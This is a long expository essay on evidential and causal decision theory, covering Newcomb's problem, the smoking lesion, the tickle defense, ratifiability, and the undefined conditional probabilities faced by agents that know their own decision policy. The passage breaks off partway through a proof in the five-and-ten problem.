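# Conditioning on one's own action when an agent knows its own decision policy

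## Acts as evidence, and what it means to know one's own policy

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose without knowing everything that affects the outcome. The usual method is to list the available acts and the possible states of the world, then give each combination of act and state a utility, a number for how good its outcome would be. An act's expected utility is the sum of its utilities, each multiplied by a probability, and the agent should pick an act with the highest expected utility. The probabilities are degrees of belief, or how confident the agent is, and two sensible people may differ over them.

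Since the 1970s, philosophers have disagreed about which probabilities an agent should use to calculate expected utility. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), which Richard Jeffrey developed in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on performing it. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent should choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed the probabilities of whatever the act cannot influence. The two theories give the same advice for most everyday choices. They differ when an act is evidence of something it does not cause, such as a hidden illness or another person's earlier guess. But an act is evidence only for someone who does not already know what it would reveal, and an agent may know a great deal about how it makes its choices. EDT's advice therefore depends on how much the agent knows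 about this, and at the extreme, so does whether EDT can compare the acts at all.

### The two formulas

An example in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates the case for letting probabilities vary with the act. A student is deciding whether to study for an exam or have fun instead. She should study, even though having fun has the higher utility both if she passes (5 against 1) and if she fails (−2 against −8), because studying raises her chance of passing from 20 percent to 90 percent. The expected utility of studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6.

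EDT and CDT agree that the student is mistaken, but they explain her mistake differently. An evidential theorist objects that she is more likely to pass given that she studies. A causal theorist objects that studying helps cause her to pass, so passing is not a proper *state*, meaning a fact that matters to the outcome and that the act does not cause.

Take two acts, A1 and A2, and two states, S1 and S2. Let u(A, S) be the utility of doing A when S holds, P(S) the agent's probability for S, and P(S|A) its probability for S conditional on A. In the form that Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, gives them, the rules tell the agent to maximise these quantities:

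EDT: V(A) = P(S1|A) × u(A, S1) + P(S2|A) × u(A, S2)

CDT: U(A) = P(S1) × u(A, S1) + P(S2) × u(A, S2)

The utilities are the same in both lines. If learning which act the agent performs would not change the probability of either state, then P(S|A) = P(S) for both acts, so the two sums are equal and the two rules agree. Causal theorists have also written their rule in several other ways, some of which use probabilities of conditionals such as "if I were to do A, S would hold". Those versions lead to the same choices in the cases below.

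### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case of conflict in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already guessed which it will do. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it guessed that the agent would take only that box, and left the box empty if it guessed that the agent would take both. The agent knows all this and that the predictor is usually right.

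| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick wrote only of "enormous confidence" in the predictor. The reliability of 90 percent is a later convenience, which appears for instance in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008). Suppose that it holds for both acts, and let utility equal dollars. Then the probability of the million is 0.9 given one-boxing and 0.1 given two-boxing, and EDT's sums are

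V(one box) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000

V(two boxes) = 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000.

EDT therefore recommends taking one box, and by a wide margin. With these payoffs, it favors one-boxing whenever the predictor's reliability exceeds 50.05 percent, which is barely better than chance.

CDT's calculation does not use the predictor's reliability. The predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, and the agent can't change that now, so the same probability p for the million goes into both sums. One-boxing is worth 1,000,000p. Two-boxing is worth 1,001,000p + 1,000(1 − p), which comes to 1,000,000p + 1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth exactly 1,000 more, whatever p is. Decision theorists say that two-boxing *dominates* one-boxing because it does better in each state and the act has no influence over which state holds. A causal theorist can grant that one-boxing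 is excellent evidence of a million, but gives that evidence no weight when comparing the two acts.

Defenders of one-boxing point out that one-boxers nearly always leave rich and two-boxers nearly always leave with $1,000. Causal decision theorists reply that the predictor offered the two groups different things. One-boxers were choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, so their wealth is no more a reason to take one box than the wealth of business-class passengers is a reason to buy the more expensive ticket. Two-boxers also argue that a friend who could see into the opaque box would advise taking both boxes whether it was full or empty, and that the agent can follow this advice without hearing it. Neither argument has settled the dispute. In Gardner's 1974 column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, Nozick reported that among the first 148 letters readers sent to *Scientific American*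 about the problem, he counted 89 for one box and 37 for two.

### The smoking lesion

EDT seems less intuitive in a medical case that philosophers usually call the smoking lesion. In this case, smoking is harmless, but a lesion that some people are born with causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Smokers therefore get cancer more often than non-smokers, though quitting protects nobody. In the 1950s, tobacco companies promoted a similar hypothesis, with a gene in place of the lesion, hoping that people who believed it would keep smoking.

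Suppose someone believes the story but does not know whether she has the lesion. She enjoys smoking, but her dread of cancer is much stronger. CDT recommends smoking, since it gives her pleasure and does not change her risk. EDT seems to recommend abstaining, because smoking would be bad news about her health. That looks like avoiding the doctor so as not to be ill. Lewis (1988), in *Causal decision theory*, accused EDT of commending "an irrational policy of managing the news" about things beyond the agent's control.

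Nozick described a similar case, in which a man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them carried a gene for both a fatal disease and a bent for scholarship. The son would prefer an academic life but becomes a baseball player, because that would be a sign that he lacks the gene. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild" and expected everyone to agree, although most of his correspondents were happy to reason the same way about the boxes in Newcomb's problem.

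The lesion case differs importantly from Newcomb's problem because it specifies how the hidden cause leads to the act. The lesion produces a desire to smoke, which a person can notice before she acts on it. If she already feels the craving, it is not obvious that lighting the cigarette gives her any further evidence that she has the lesion. In *Rational Decision and Causality*, Eells developed this idea into a general argument that EDT, properly applied, agrees with CDT.

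### Screening off, and the ratio behind conditional probability

The exact form of "what would it add?" is a relation that the philosopher Hans Reichenbach named *screening off*. A fact T screens off an act A from a state S when, once T is known, learning A does not change the probability of S:

P(S | T and A) = P(S | T).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives a numerical example from Reichenbach. The leading man and leading lady of a touring company eat at the same restaurants. On one night in ten the food is bad, and each falls ill with probability 0.8. On other nights each falls ill with probability 0.1. Overall, the leading lady is ill with probability 0.17. Given that the leading man is ill, this rises to about 0.43, because his illness is evidence that the food was bad. But if the manager already knows that the food was bad, the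 probability that the leading lady is ill is 0.8, and learning that the leading man is ill doesn't change it. In the lesion story, the craving might correspond to the bad food, and smoking and cancer to the two actors' illnesses.

Screening off and EDT both rest on conditional probability, which the textbooks define as a ratio:

P(S|A) = P(S and A) / P(A), provided that P(A) is above zero.

The ratio formula for conditional probability divides by the probability of the act, so an agent that uses EDT needs a probability for its own act before it can evaluate that act. The size of that probability hardly matters, provided it is above zero. Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem gives probability 0.5 to taking one box, and 0.45 to taking one box and finding the million. The ratio is 0.45/0.5 = 0.9. If the agent becomes nearly sure that it will take both boxes, so that one-boxing has probability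 0.01, but trusts the predictor as much as before, the ratio is 0.009/0.01, which is still 0.9. If one-boxing has probability zero, the ratio is 0/0, which has no value. Hájek (2003), in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, calls the ratio analysis "mute" in such cases, but he thinks the conditional probability may still exist and would take conditional probability as the basic notion.

This gap is awkward for EDT because an agent must evaluate even the acts she will reject in order to have grounds for rejecting them. A weather forecaster, by contrast, can often ignore what would follow from an event that is certain not to happen. Easwaran, in *Conditional Probabilities*, calls the quantities EDT needs "action probabilities" and observes that they must exist for every possible act. The requirement that each act under evaluation have a probability above zero is called *positivity*.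 CDT's formula does not impose this requirement because it uses the unconditional P(S).

Positivity also matters for screening off, because the equation that defines screening off conditions on both T and A. If T rules out A, the left-hand side is undefined, so the equation neither holds nor fails.

### Three degrees of self-knowledge

"Knowing how one decides" can mean several things, and arguments about EDT go wrong when they slide from one to another.

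An agent may know its beliefs and desires, that is, how probable it thinks the various states are and how much it wants the various outcomes. The smoker who notices her craving and admits how much she fears cancer has this kind of knowledge, but that is not the same as knowing what she will do, or even how likely she is to do it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Paul Horwich made this objection to Eells, arguing that an agent may know that her choice results from her beliefs and desires without knowing the mechanism that turns them into a choice. She may doubt, for instance, that she maximises expected utility.

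Knowledge of one's *policy* fills that gap. A policy is a function from the agent's situation to an act, or to a probability distribution over acts. In the second case, an agent that knows its policy knows, for example, that when it faces these two boxes it takes only the opaque box with probability 0.7. An agent could learn its policy by reflecting on its desires and its decision rule together. It could also learn it from a record of its past choices, and then it might know its policy quite well with little idea of what it wants or why.

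An agent has the highest degree of self-knowledge when it knows which act it will perform. It then gives that act probability one and every alternative probability zero. This knowledge too can come from outside, if someone trustworthy has read the predictor's notes and tells the agent what it is about to do.

An agent that knows its own policy can sometimes deduce its act. Let π(A|x) be the probability that policy π gives to act A in situation x. If the policy is deterministic, then in each situation π(A|x) is 1 for exactly one act and 0 for the rest. If the agent is certain that its policy is π and its situation is x, and it works out what π yields at x, it becomes certain of one act and gives the others probability zero. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, start from this case when they ask how an artificial agent should evaluate its options. They note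 that a deterministic procedure in a deterministic environment will select exactly one action, and that an accurate enough description of the environment already implies which one.

An agent that knows its policy may still not know its act if the policy is random or the agent doesn't know its situation. If it decides by tossing a coin, it can know its policy completely and still give each act a probability of one half. A dinner guest may follow a fixed rule of bringing white wine with chicken and red with beef, but she cannot say which bottle she will bring until she remembers what her hosts are serving.

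The least obvious condition is that the agent can work out the answer. Nozick remarked in the same column that determinism does not entail predictability, even in principle, since the laws that fix events might not be computable. Even a computable policy can be hard to predict, just as a person can have a program's full text and not know what it will print until she runs it. Standard probability theory leaves out this difficulty because it requires an agent to be certain of every logical consequence of what it is certain of. An agent that met this requirement would know the output as soon as it knew the policy and the situation, but real agents have to calculate it. If the policy is to weigh the acts and take the best, calculating its output may be the same process as deciding, so that the agent learns what it will do only as it makes up its mind.

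These distinctions matter for EDT in two ways, which Newcomb's problem illustrates. Suppose the agent learns something about itself that screens off its choice from the prediction, and both choices still have nonzero probability. Its act is then no longer evidence about the prediction, so the million has the same probability, m, conditional on either act. EDT values taking one box at 1,000,000m and taking two at 1,000,000m + 1,000, so it recommends two boxes, as CDT does. Suppose instead the agent learns for certain that it will take both boxes. V(two boxes) has a value, but V(one box) contains 0/0, so EDT cannot compare the two acts. Which degree of self-knowledge removes the evidence in an act, and which makes it impossible to condition on the alternatives?

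## The tickle defense: knowing one's beliefs and desires removes the evidence in the act

The philosopher Ellery Eells argued in 1981 that an agent who knows her own beliefs and desires learns nothing more about a hidden cause from her own act, so EDT recommends the same act as CDT. He expanded the argument in his 1982 book. Philosophers call it the tickle defense of EDT, after its simplest version. Huttegger imagines an agent in Newcomb's problem who feels a tickle in her left little finger if the opaque box holds the million, and feels nothing if it is empty. Once she has noticed whether her finger tickles, her choice of boxes gives her no further evidence about the million.

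Few decisions come with a tickle that the agent can feel. Eells argued that a sophisticated agent always has a substitute, the *metatickle*, which is a proposition describing her own beliefs and desires.

Eells thought that taking both boxes was correct, and he wanted to show that EDT could reach this answer without any causal notions in its formula. Part of EDT's appeal was its simplicity. As Khan (2023) points out in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, EDT's formula gives an act the same value however one divides up the possibilities, so unlike CDT's formula, it does not need a list of proper states.

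### The argument line by line

Suppose that a hidden cause C makes an act A more likely and also affects a state S that the agent cares about. Eells assumed that C can move a rational person toward A only by giving her beliefs and desires that make A the best act by her own lights. He also assumed that the agent believes this about herself, which matters because the probabilities in EDT's formula are hers. Let T be the full description of her beliefs and desires. Khan sets out the reasoning in symbols. With the unstated steps filled in, it has four premises:

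1. The cause works only through T: P(A | T and C) = P(A | T and not C).
2. The agent is certain of T: P(T) = 1.
3. The state depends on the act only through the cause: P(S | A and C and T) = P(S | C and T), and the same holds with "not A" in place of A or "not C" in place of C.
4. Each act keeps a positive probability: P(A | T) lies strictly between 0 and 1.

P(A | T) is an average of the two probabilities in premise 1. Since those two are equal, each of them equals P(A | T). Bayes' theorem then gives

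P(C | A and T) = P(A | C and T) × P(C | T) / P(A | T) = P(C | T).

The same steps with "not A" also give P(C | T), so the act does not change the agent's opinion about the cause. The calculation divides by P(A | T) for one act and by 1 − P(A | T) for the other, so it needs premise 4.

To get from the cause to the state, split P(S | A and T) according to whether the cause is present. Premise 3 removes A from each part:

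P(S | A and T) = P(S | C and T) × P(C | T) + P(S | not C and T) × P(not C | T) = P(S | T).

So T screens off the act from the state. Every step so far is conditional on T, so even an agent who had never examined herself could accept it. Premise 2 lets the agent drop this condition, because if T has probability one, conditioning on it changes nothing, and P(S | A) = P(S) = P(S | not A). The formulas of EDT and CDT then contain the same numbers.

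Premise 3 describes what Reichenbach called a conjunctive fork, in which a common cause screens off its effects from each other, as the bad food did for the two actors. Not every common cause does this. In *Common Causes and Decision Theory* (1986), Eells and Sober defended EDT without assuming a conjunctive fork, basing their argument on the nature of rational deliberation instead.

### The smoker who notices her craving

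Suppose a woman thinks she has a 50% chance of having the lesion. She desires to smoke with probability 0.9 if she has the lesion and 0.1 if she does not. She smokes with probability 0.8 if she has the desire and 0.1 if she does not. Smoking is worth 10 to her, and the lesion causes a cancer worth −100.

Before she notices whether she desires to smoke, her act is strong evidence about the lesion. She smokes with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73 if she has the lesion, and 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17 if she does not. The lesion therefore has probability 0.73/(0.73 + 0.17), or about 0.81, given that she smokes, and 0.27/(0.27 + 0.83), or about 0.25, given that she abstains. Once she notices the desire, the lesion has probability 0.9 whether she smokes or not.

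| What she has noticed | P(lesion given smoking) | P(lesion given abstaining) | V(smoke) | V(abstain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.81 | 0.25 | −71.1 | −24.5 |
| A desire to smoke | 0.9 | 0.9 | −80 | −90 |
| No desire to smoke | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | −10 |

EDT recommends abstaining before she introspects and smoking afterward. Oddly, it then recommends smoking whether or not she finds the craving, provided that smoking would still be worth 10 to her without it. The initial advice to abstain came entirely from treating the act as evidence of what she would find by introspecting. CDT favors smoking by 10 points in all three rows.

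A smoker who notices her desire to smoke gets bad news, which makes both smoking and abstaining look worse. But she gets it before she chooses, so abstaining can no longer keep her from learning it. This answers Lewis's complaint about managing the news, at least when the smoker can feel her craving.

She doesn't have to be completely certain of the craving. If she is 99 percent sure of it, the lesion has probability 0.899 given smoking and 0.865 given abstaining. This difference lowers the expected utility of smoking by 3.4 points, which is less than the 10 points smoking is worth, so EDT still recommends it. EDT stops recommending smoking if her confidence falls below about 97 percent. The amount of doubt that leaves the recommendation unchanged depends on the stakes, and it is very small in Newcomb's problem, where EDT recommends taking two boxes only if the probability of the million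 given one-boxing exceeds its probability given two-boxing by less than 0.001.

Premise 4 holds in the example because a woman with the craving still abstains one time in five. But the craving is only part of T. If she also knew her other beliefs and desires, and knew that she follows EDT, she might deduce that she will smoke, and abstaining would then have probability zero.

### Jeffrey's version and the test of ratifiability

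Jeffrey, whose theory was under attack, reached a similar position without mentioning hidden causes. He argued in 1981 that an agent acts on the credences and desires she has when deliberation ends, which may differ from the ones she began with. Her choice of boxes is evidence about the prediction when she starts deliberating, but by the end she knows what she prefers, and carrying out the choice should reveal nothing more. Huttegger objects that neither Jeffrey nor Eells explained how deliberation gets the agent to that point. Skyrms and Huttegger each later tried to fill this gap with models.

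In the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision*, Jeffrey turned the idea into a test. An act is *ratifiable* if it still looks best after the agent has updated on having decided to perform it. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, quotes Jeffrey's "romantic" summary of the rule: "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen." He also gives it an exact form. Write d(A) for the final decision to do A, and V(B | d(A)) for the value that EDT assigns to B once the agent has updated on that decision. Then A is ratifiable if, for every alternative B,

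V(A | d(A)) ≥ V(B | d(A)).

Sobel's version has to treat deciding and doing as separate events, because if the agent updated on the act itself, every alternative would have probability zero and V would be undefined for it. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, avoids this problem by updating on the act but scoring the alternatives with CDT's formula. That formula requires the causal judgment about states that Jeffrey had hoped to do without.

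Suppose the predictor is right 90 percent of the time, and any slip between deciding and acting is independent of what the boxes contain. If the agent supposes that she has decided to take one box, the million has probability 0.9 whatever she then does. Taking one box is then worth 900,000 and taking both is worth 901,000, so one-boxing is not ratifiable. If she supposes that she has decided to take both, the million has probability 0.1. Taking both is then worth 101,000 and taking one is worth 100,000, so two-boxing is the only ratifiable choice.

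Some problems have no ratifiable act. Skyrms describes a "Mean Demon" who has predicted which of two acts the agent will choose and penalises her if the prediction is right, by 50 for the first act and 100 for the second. There is no penalty if the prediction is wrong, so whichever act she settles on, the other then looks better. Skyrms suggests that an agent who foresees this may as well ignore ratifiability and take the act with the highest current expected utility.

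Causal theorists disagree about whether to insist on a ratifiable act even when one exists. In *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, Armendt (1988) considers an example from Eells and William Harper in which a reliable predictor has forecast only whether the agent will choose act C.

| | Predictor forecast C | Predictor forecast not C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 2 |

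Only B is ratifiable. CDT recommends B if the agent's initial probability for a forecast of C is below 1/3, C if it is between 1/3 and 1/2, and A if it is above 1/2. Eells and Harper thought the answer should be B in every case, and so CDT needed a supplement. Armendt replies that an agent should act on the probabilities she has, including anything she learns from watching herself deliberate, and that CDT's recommendations are not wrong for an agent who has learned nothing.

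### Must the cause work through beliefs and desires?

Most criticism has focused on Premise 1. A hidden cause might change how an agent decides without changing her beliefs and desires. Eells, whom Khan quotes, answered that a rational agent will regard any such effect as negligible, because her training, genetic make-up and whatever else made her rational will overwhelm it. That is plausible for a lesion that makes people crave cigarettes, but less so for a predictor who may have studied her whole way of thinking. In a 1984 paper, Eells compared three kinds of metatickle defense and, according to the abstract on PhilArchive, found weaknesses in all of them, though he thought one was stronger than the others.

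A hidden cause might also interfere after the agent has decided. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen raised this possibility with a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners must each choose whether to confess. Each serves four years if both confess and one year if neither does. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves ten years. Each prisoner takes his own choice as strong evidence of the other's, so EDT values silence at about −1 and confessing at about −4. Jeffrey's test ordinarily reverses this ranking, because only confessing is ratifiable. A prisoner who has decided to confess expects that the other man has confessed too, so silence would get him ten years instead of four. A prisoner who has decided on silence expects the other man to be silent, so confessing would set him free.

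Van Fraassen added that a prisoner might decide to confess but fail to do so, and that whatever made him slip would probably make the other prisoner slip too. If a prisoner has decided to confess, his silence would be evidence that something had interfered, probably with both of them. Silence is therefore again worth about −1 and confessing about −4, so silence is now the ratifiable act. Jeffrey was sure that a prisoner should still confess, and he conceded in the 1983 edition that his test gave the right answer in many of the troublesome cases but "alas! not all".

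EDT evaluates silence using only the cases in which the prisoner stays silent. Once he has decided to confess, all of those cases are slips, no matter how rare slips are.

Armendt uses the example against Eells. The slip does not come from the prisoner's beliefs, desires or deliberation, so even full knowledge of them will not screen off his act from the other man's. To rule out such cases, Eells needs a further condition, which Armendt calls symmetric fallibility. Given T and the state, the agent must be as likely to choose A and end up not doing it as to choose against A and end up doing it. Eells and Sober defended a similar condition. They argued that if an agent thinks her act will match the hidden state however she deliberates, there is little point in her applying standards of rational choice, so EDT's failure in such a case counts little against it. Armendt accepts this where deliberation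 makes no difference at all, but slips can be more likely in one direction than the other without making any act inevitable. Van Fraassen's prisoners nearly always do what they decide to do, so decision theory still seems to apply to them.

An evidentialist can also escape the problem by comparing decisions instead of acts. Armendt grants, for the sake of argument, that T screens off the prisoner's decision from the other man's conduct. If the prisoner rarely fails to act as he decides, a rule that ranked decisions would therefore rank deciding to confess above deciding not to.

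Sobel found van Fraassen's story contrived. A truck, a stroke or a dose of truth serum might prevent a man from doing what he has decided, but this is unlikely to happen to both prisoners at once. In his own objection, Sobel grants Eells that deliberation makes acts and states independent, but argues that EDT can still go wrong. In his Popcorn Problem, a man in a cinema wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. He also believes that the screen flashes a subliminal signal when, and only when, there is popcorn, and that he will go to the lobby only if the signal influences him. Going to the lobby would therefore be almost conclusive evidence, for him, that there is popcorn.

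Sobel gives no figures, but suppose that getting popcorn is worth 10, a wasted trip −10, missing available popcorn −2, and staying put when there is none 0. If the probability of popcorn is 0.05, going has a value of −9 under CDT and staying has a value of −0.1. If the probability rises to 0.95 given that he goes, going has a value of 9 under EDT. As he leans toward going, he becomes more confident that there is popcorn, which makes going look better still. He may end up nearly certain of popcorn whatever he does. Act and state are then independent, as Eells wanted, but he is going to get popcorn when there is none. The change in probability can mislead him because neither act dominates in the Popcorn Problem, whereas two-boxing dominates one-boxing and so remains better whatever the probability of the million.

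Eells's defenders can reply that the man thought he would go only under the influence of the signal, but now he is leaning toward going because of a calculation. If he knows that, his leaning is no longer a sign of popcorn, so the probability should stay near 0.05 and under EDT he should stay in his seat. This reply does not work against another version that Sobel mentions, in which the manager reliably predicts which customers will buy popcorn and stocks it for them, because he could have foreseen the calculation.

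Skyrms's "Nice Demon" has the same structure with simpler numbers. The demon has predicted which of two acts the agent will choose. If the prediction is right, she gets 1 for the first act or 2 for the second. She is certain that the prediction is right, and 90% confident that the demon predicted the first act. The two acts have values of 0.9 and 0.2 under CDT, and 1 and 2 under EDT. Both acts are ratifiable, so Jeffrey's test cannot settle the disagreement. But EDT's recommendation is much less clearly wrong here than in the cinema case, because an agent who firmly intends the second act can expect to get 2.

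Sobel's longer paper, *Defenses and conservative revisions of evidential decision theories*, adds that ideal followers of the two theories would sometimes hope for different things even when they had nothing to decide. Sobel counts this against the defense because a theory of rational choice should, in Sobel's view, fit with a theory of what it is rational to want to be true.

### Is two-boxing a gain for EDT?

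Eells intended the argument to bring EDT into agreement with CDT, but many evidentialists do not want that agreement. Huttegger says they can either defend one-boxing or bring causal considerations into EDT. He lists Arif Ahmed both among contemporary philosophers who lean toward EDT and among critics of the metatickle argument.

Some evidentialists resist the tickle defense because they think it fixes a problem that EDT doesn't have. Khan explains that evidentialists rank acts by their news value, so an agent should prefer the act she would rather learn she had performed, and that they deny that causal influence matters to practical rationality. Someone who learns that she has taken one box can expect a million dollars. Evidentialists who consider this a good reason to take one box see EDT's recommendation to do so as a strength of the theory.

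One-boxers can also complain that the defense changes the problem. Suppose T screens off the choice from the prediction, so that the million has the same probability, m, given either act. The predictor is then right about one-boxing with probability m and about two-boxing with probability 1 − m. These probabilities add up to one, so they cannot both be 90 percent. An agent who still thinks the predictor is 90 percent reliable on both acts after examining herself must think it has detected something her beliefs and desires leave out. Huttegger accepts that this opinion is not obviously irrational. Lewis, though a two-boxer, made the related objection that decision theory should also serve agents who lack this self-knowledge.

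Medical cases are harder for one-boxers. *Egan and Agents* retells Huw Price's variant of the smoking lesion, in which an early stage of migraine gives Coco an urge to eat chocolate. Almost anyone would tell Coco to eat it. An evidentialist might therefore want the tickle defense to work for Coco but fail in Newcomb's problem. Talbott (1987), in *Standard and non-standard Newcomb problems*, gives a reason to treat the two cases differently. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor genuinely foresees the choice. A genetic cause is more like a predictor who makes her forecast come true by interfering with the agent's decision, and Talbott argues that EDT and CDT, properly qualified, do not diverge in such cases. Eells would answer that a genuine predictor must also base her forecast on something in the agent, and that in a rational agent this can only be something that works through the agent's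 beliefs and desires.

If EDT always agreed with CDT, it could also lose a case that counts in its favor. In an example by Andy Egan, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he is confident that only a psychopath would press it, and he would much rather live with psychopaths than die. Most people think he should not press it, and EDT implies the same, because pressing would be evidence that he is a psychopath. CDT implies that he should press, because he starts out confident that he is not one. If Paul's knowledge of his own beliefs and desires screened off pressing from psychopathy, EDT would also imply that he should press, unless that knowledge had already convinced him that he might well be a psychopath.

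## The view that full self-knowledge leaves untaken acts with no conditional probability

The tickle defense requires an agent who knows much, but not everything, about herself, because its fourth premise is that each act has a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an accurate model of a deterministic agent and its environment violates this premise by assigning probability zero to every act but one. EDT can then calculate a value only for that act, so it cannot compare the act with its alternatives.

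Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, derive the same 0/0 for agents that are part of the world they reason about. A person playing a video game can treat the result as a function of the buttons she presses. An agent inside its environment has no such function, because its own act is a fact about the environment that it may be able to predict like any other. Demski and Garrabrant add that the problem affects agents with limited computing power, which can still work out what they will do, as well as ideal agents, which are certain of everything that follows from their source code. Their concern is that the standard method fails on a decision as simple as taking the larger of two sums of money; they aren't predicting that future machines will stall in this way.

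A defender of EDT can reply that an agent normally learns its act by comparing the options, so it becomes certain only after it has finished comparing them. That seems right for an agent who can predict its act only by deliberating. The reply does not cover an agent who has read the predictor's notes, or one that finds a short proof about its own program without running it. It also does not cover an ideal Bayesian agent, which is certain of its act from the start. The argument therefore counts against EDT with the ratio formula as a rule for ideal agents, but it does not settle how often real agents face undefined conditional probabilities.

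### Independence that carries no information

Certainty about one's own act can seem like the limiting case of the tickle defense. An agent who already knows what she will do learns nothing by doing it, so her act seems independent of every hidden state, and EDT should then agree with CDT.

In one sense the act is independent. Textbooks usually define independence by a product:

P(S and A) = P(S) × P(A).

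If P(A) is zero, both sides of the definition of independence, P(A & S) = P(A) × P(S), are zero whatever S is. An agent who is certain that she will take both boxes must therefore count one-boxing as independent of whether the million is there, however much she trusts the predictor. Fitelson and Hájek (2014), in *Declarations of independence*, note an even stranger result. The definition makes a proposition with probability zero independent of itself, because 0 = 0 × 0, although nothing could bear more directly on a proposition than its own truth.

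EDT needs the equation P(S|A) = P(S), which is equivalent to the product equation P(S and A) = P(S) × P(A) when P(A) is above zero. When P(A) is zero, P(S|A) is undefined. Fitelson and Hájek find the same discrepancy in screening off. If T rules out A, then P(S and A | T) = P(S | T) × P(A | T) holds automatically, while P(S | A and T) is undefined. The agent can therefore use the product equation to replace P(S|A) with P(S) in EDT's formula only for the act she is certain to perform. For every other act, the formula contains a *degenerate conditional*, a conditional probability that is undefined or arbitrary because its condition has probability zero.

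### What a slip would be evidence of

An obvious repair is to give the untaken act a tiny probability and see what happens as that probability shrinks. Take the smoker who has noticed her craving, so that the lesion has probability 0.9, and keep the earlier utilities of 10 for smoking and −100 for cancer. Now suppose that she always decides to smoke and abstains only by a slip, perhaps because she drops her last cigarette in a puddle. The slip has probability aε if she has the lesion and bε if she does not, where ε is small. Then

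P(lesion | abstain) = 0.9aε / (0.9aε + 0.1bε) = 0.9a / (0.9a + 0.1b).

The ε cancels, so the answer is the same whether she slips once in a hundred times or once in a billion, and the limit is the same too. As ε goes to zero, the probability of the lesion given smoking tends to 0.9, and the value of smoking tends to −80.

| How slips depend on the lesion | P(lesion given abstaining) | V(abstain) | EDT recommends |
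|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely with and without it (a = b) | 0.9 | −90 | Smoking |
| Nine times as likely without it (b = 9a) | 0.5 | −50 | Abstaining |
| Nine times as likely with it (a = 9b) | 0.99 | −99 | Smoking |

EDT's recommendation changes when b reaches 2.25a. In all three rows, abstaining gives her no pleasure and has no effect on the lesion. The rows differ only in the explanation of the slips. If the lesion steadies the hands, dropping a cigarette is good news because it is evidence that she doesn't have the lesion.

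The calculation also shows a weakness in the tickle defense when the agent is nearly certain how she will act. The defense's first premise is that a smoker with the craving is equally likely to smoke with and without the lesion. When b = 9a, the two probabilities are 1 − aε and 1 − 9aε, which become arbitrarily close as ε shrinks. The premise can therefore hold to any number of decimal places while the probability of the lesion given abstaining is 0.5 instead of 0.9. The same problem arises for van Fraassen's prisoner, who stays silent only when something interferes with his decision to confess.

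Hájek describes a geometric version of this problem. If a point is chosen at random on a perfect globe, how probable is it that the point lies in the western hemisphere, given that it lies on the equator? The equator has no area, so the ratio is 0/0. One could take the limit over thinner and thinner strips around the equator. Strips of even width give one half, but strips that are wider in the west give more, even though they shrink to the same line. In the smoking case, a and b correspond to the shape of the strips.

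In an example from Soares and Fallenstein, an agent is almost certain to take an inferior act and will take the best one only if cosmic rays damage its circuits. Conditional on taking the best act, it has been damaged and would pay a large sum to have itself reset, so EDT may rank the inferior act first. Every act in this example has a positive probability. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that the deeper problem is that conditional probabilities can include correlations with whatever might make the agent take the act, rather than that some of them are undefined.

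In Demski and Garrabrant's version, the agent almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray had driven it insane. If that thought is the agent's whole reason for going left, the habit sustains itself, since going right is a sign of damage only because the agent never does it for any other reason. Good-news slips have the opposite effect. With b = 9a, abstaining looks better to a smoker who expects to smoke. If she became a reliable abstainer, and slips into smoking followed the same pattern, smoking would be worth −40 to her and abstaining −90, so EDT would recommend breaking whichever habit she had.

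An evidentialist may answer that if slips follow such a pattern, they are evidence, and a good reasoner should take them into account. That is correct about slips, but the smoker is wondering whether to *decide* to abstain. The probability she has calculated covers only the cases in which she decided to smoke and failed. The case in which she decides to abstain still has probability zero.

### The five-and-ten problem

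The same problem arises for agents that reason with proofs instead of probabilities. LessWrong's *5 and 10* gives an informal version. An agent choosing between $5 and $10 supposes that it takes the $5. It knows that it always takes the larger sum, so it infers that $5 is more than $10, and therefore takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant show how a precisely specified program can make a similar mistake. The agent can take $5 or $10, and keeps what it takes. Before choosing, it tries to prove a sentence of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y", where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. Since the 10 pays more, one would expect the search to fail and the agent to take the 10.

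If the search is long enough, however, the agent takes the 5. The reason is that in formal logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the 5, it gets 5, and if it takes the 10, it gets 0". The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that P has a proof. The agent will find it and take the 5.
2. The first half of P is then true because the agent gets 5. The second half is true because the agent does not take the 10.
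3. So if P is provable, P is true, and the agent's own proof system can establish this.
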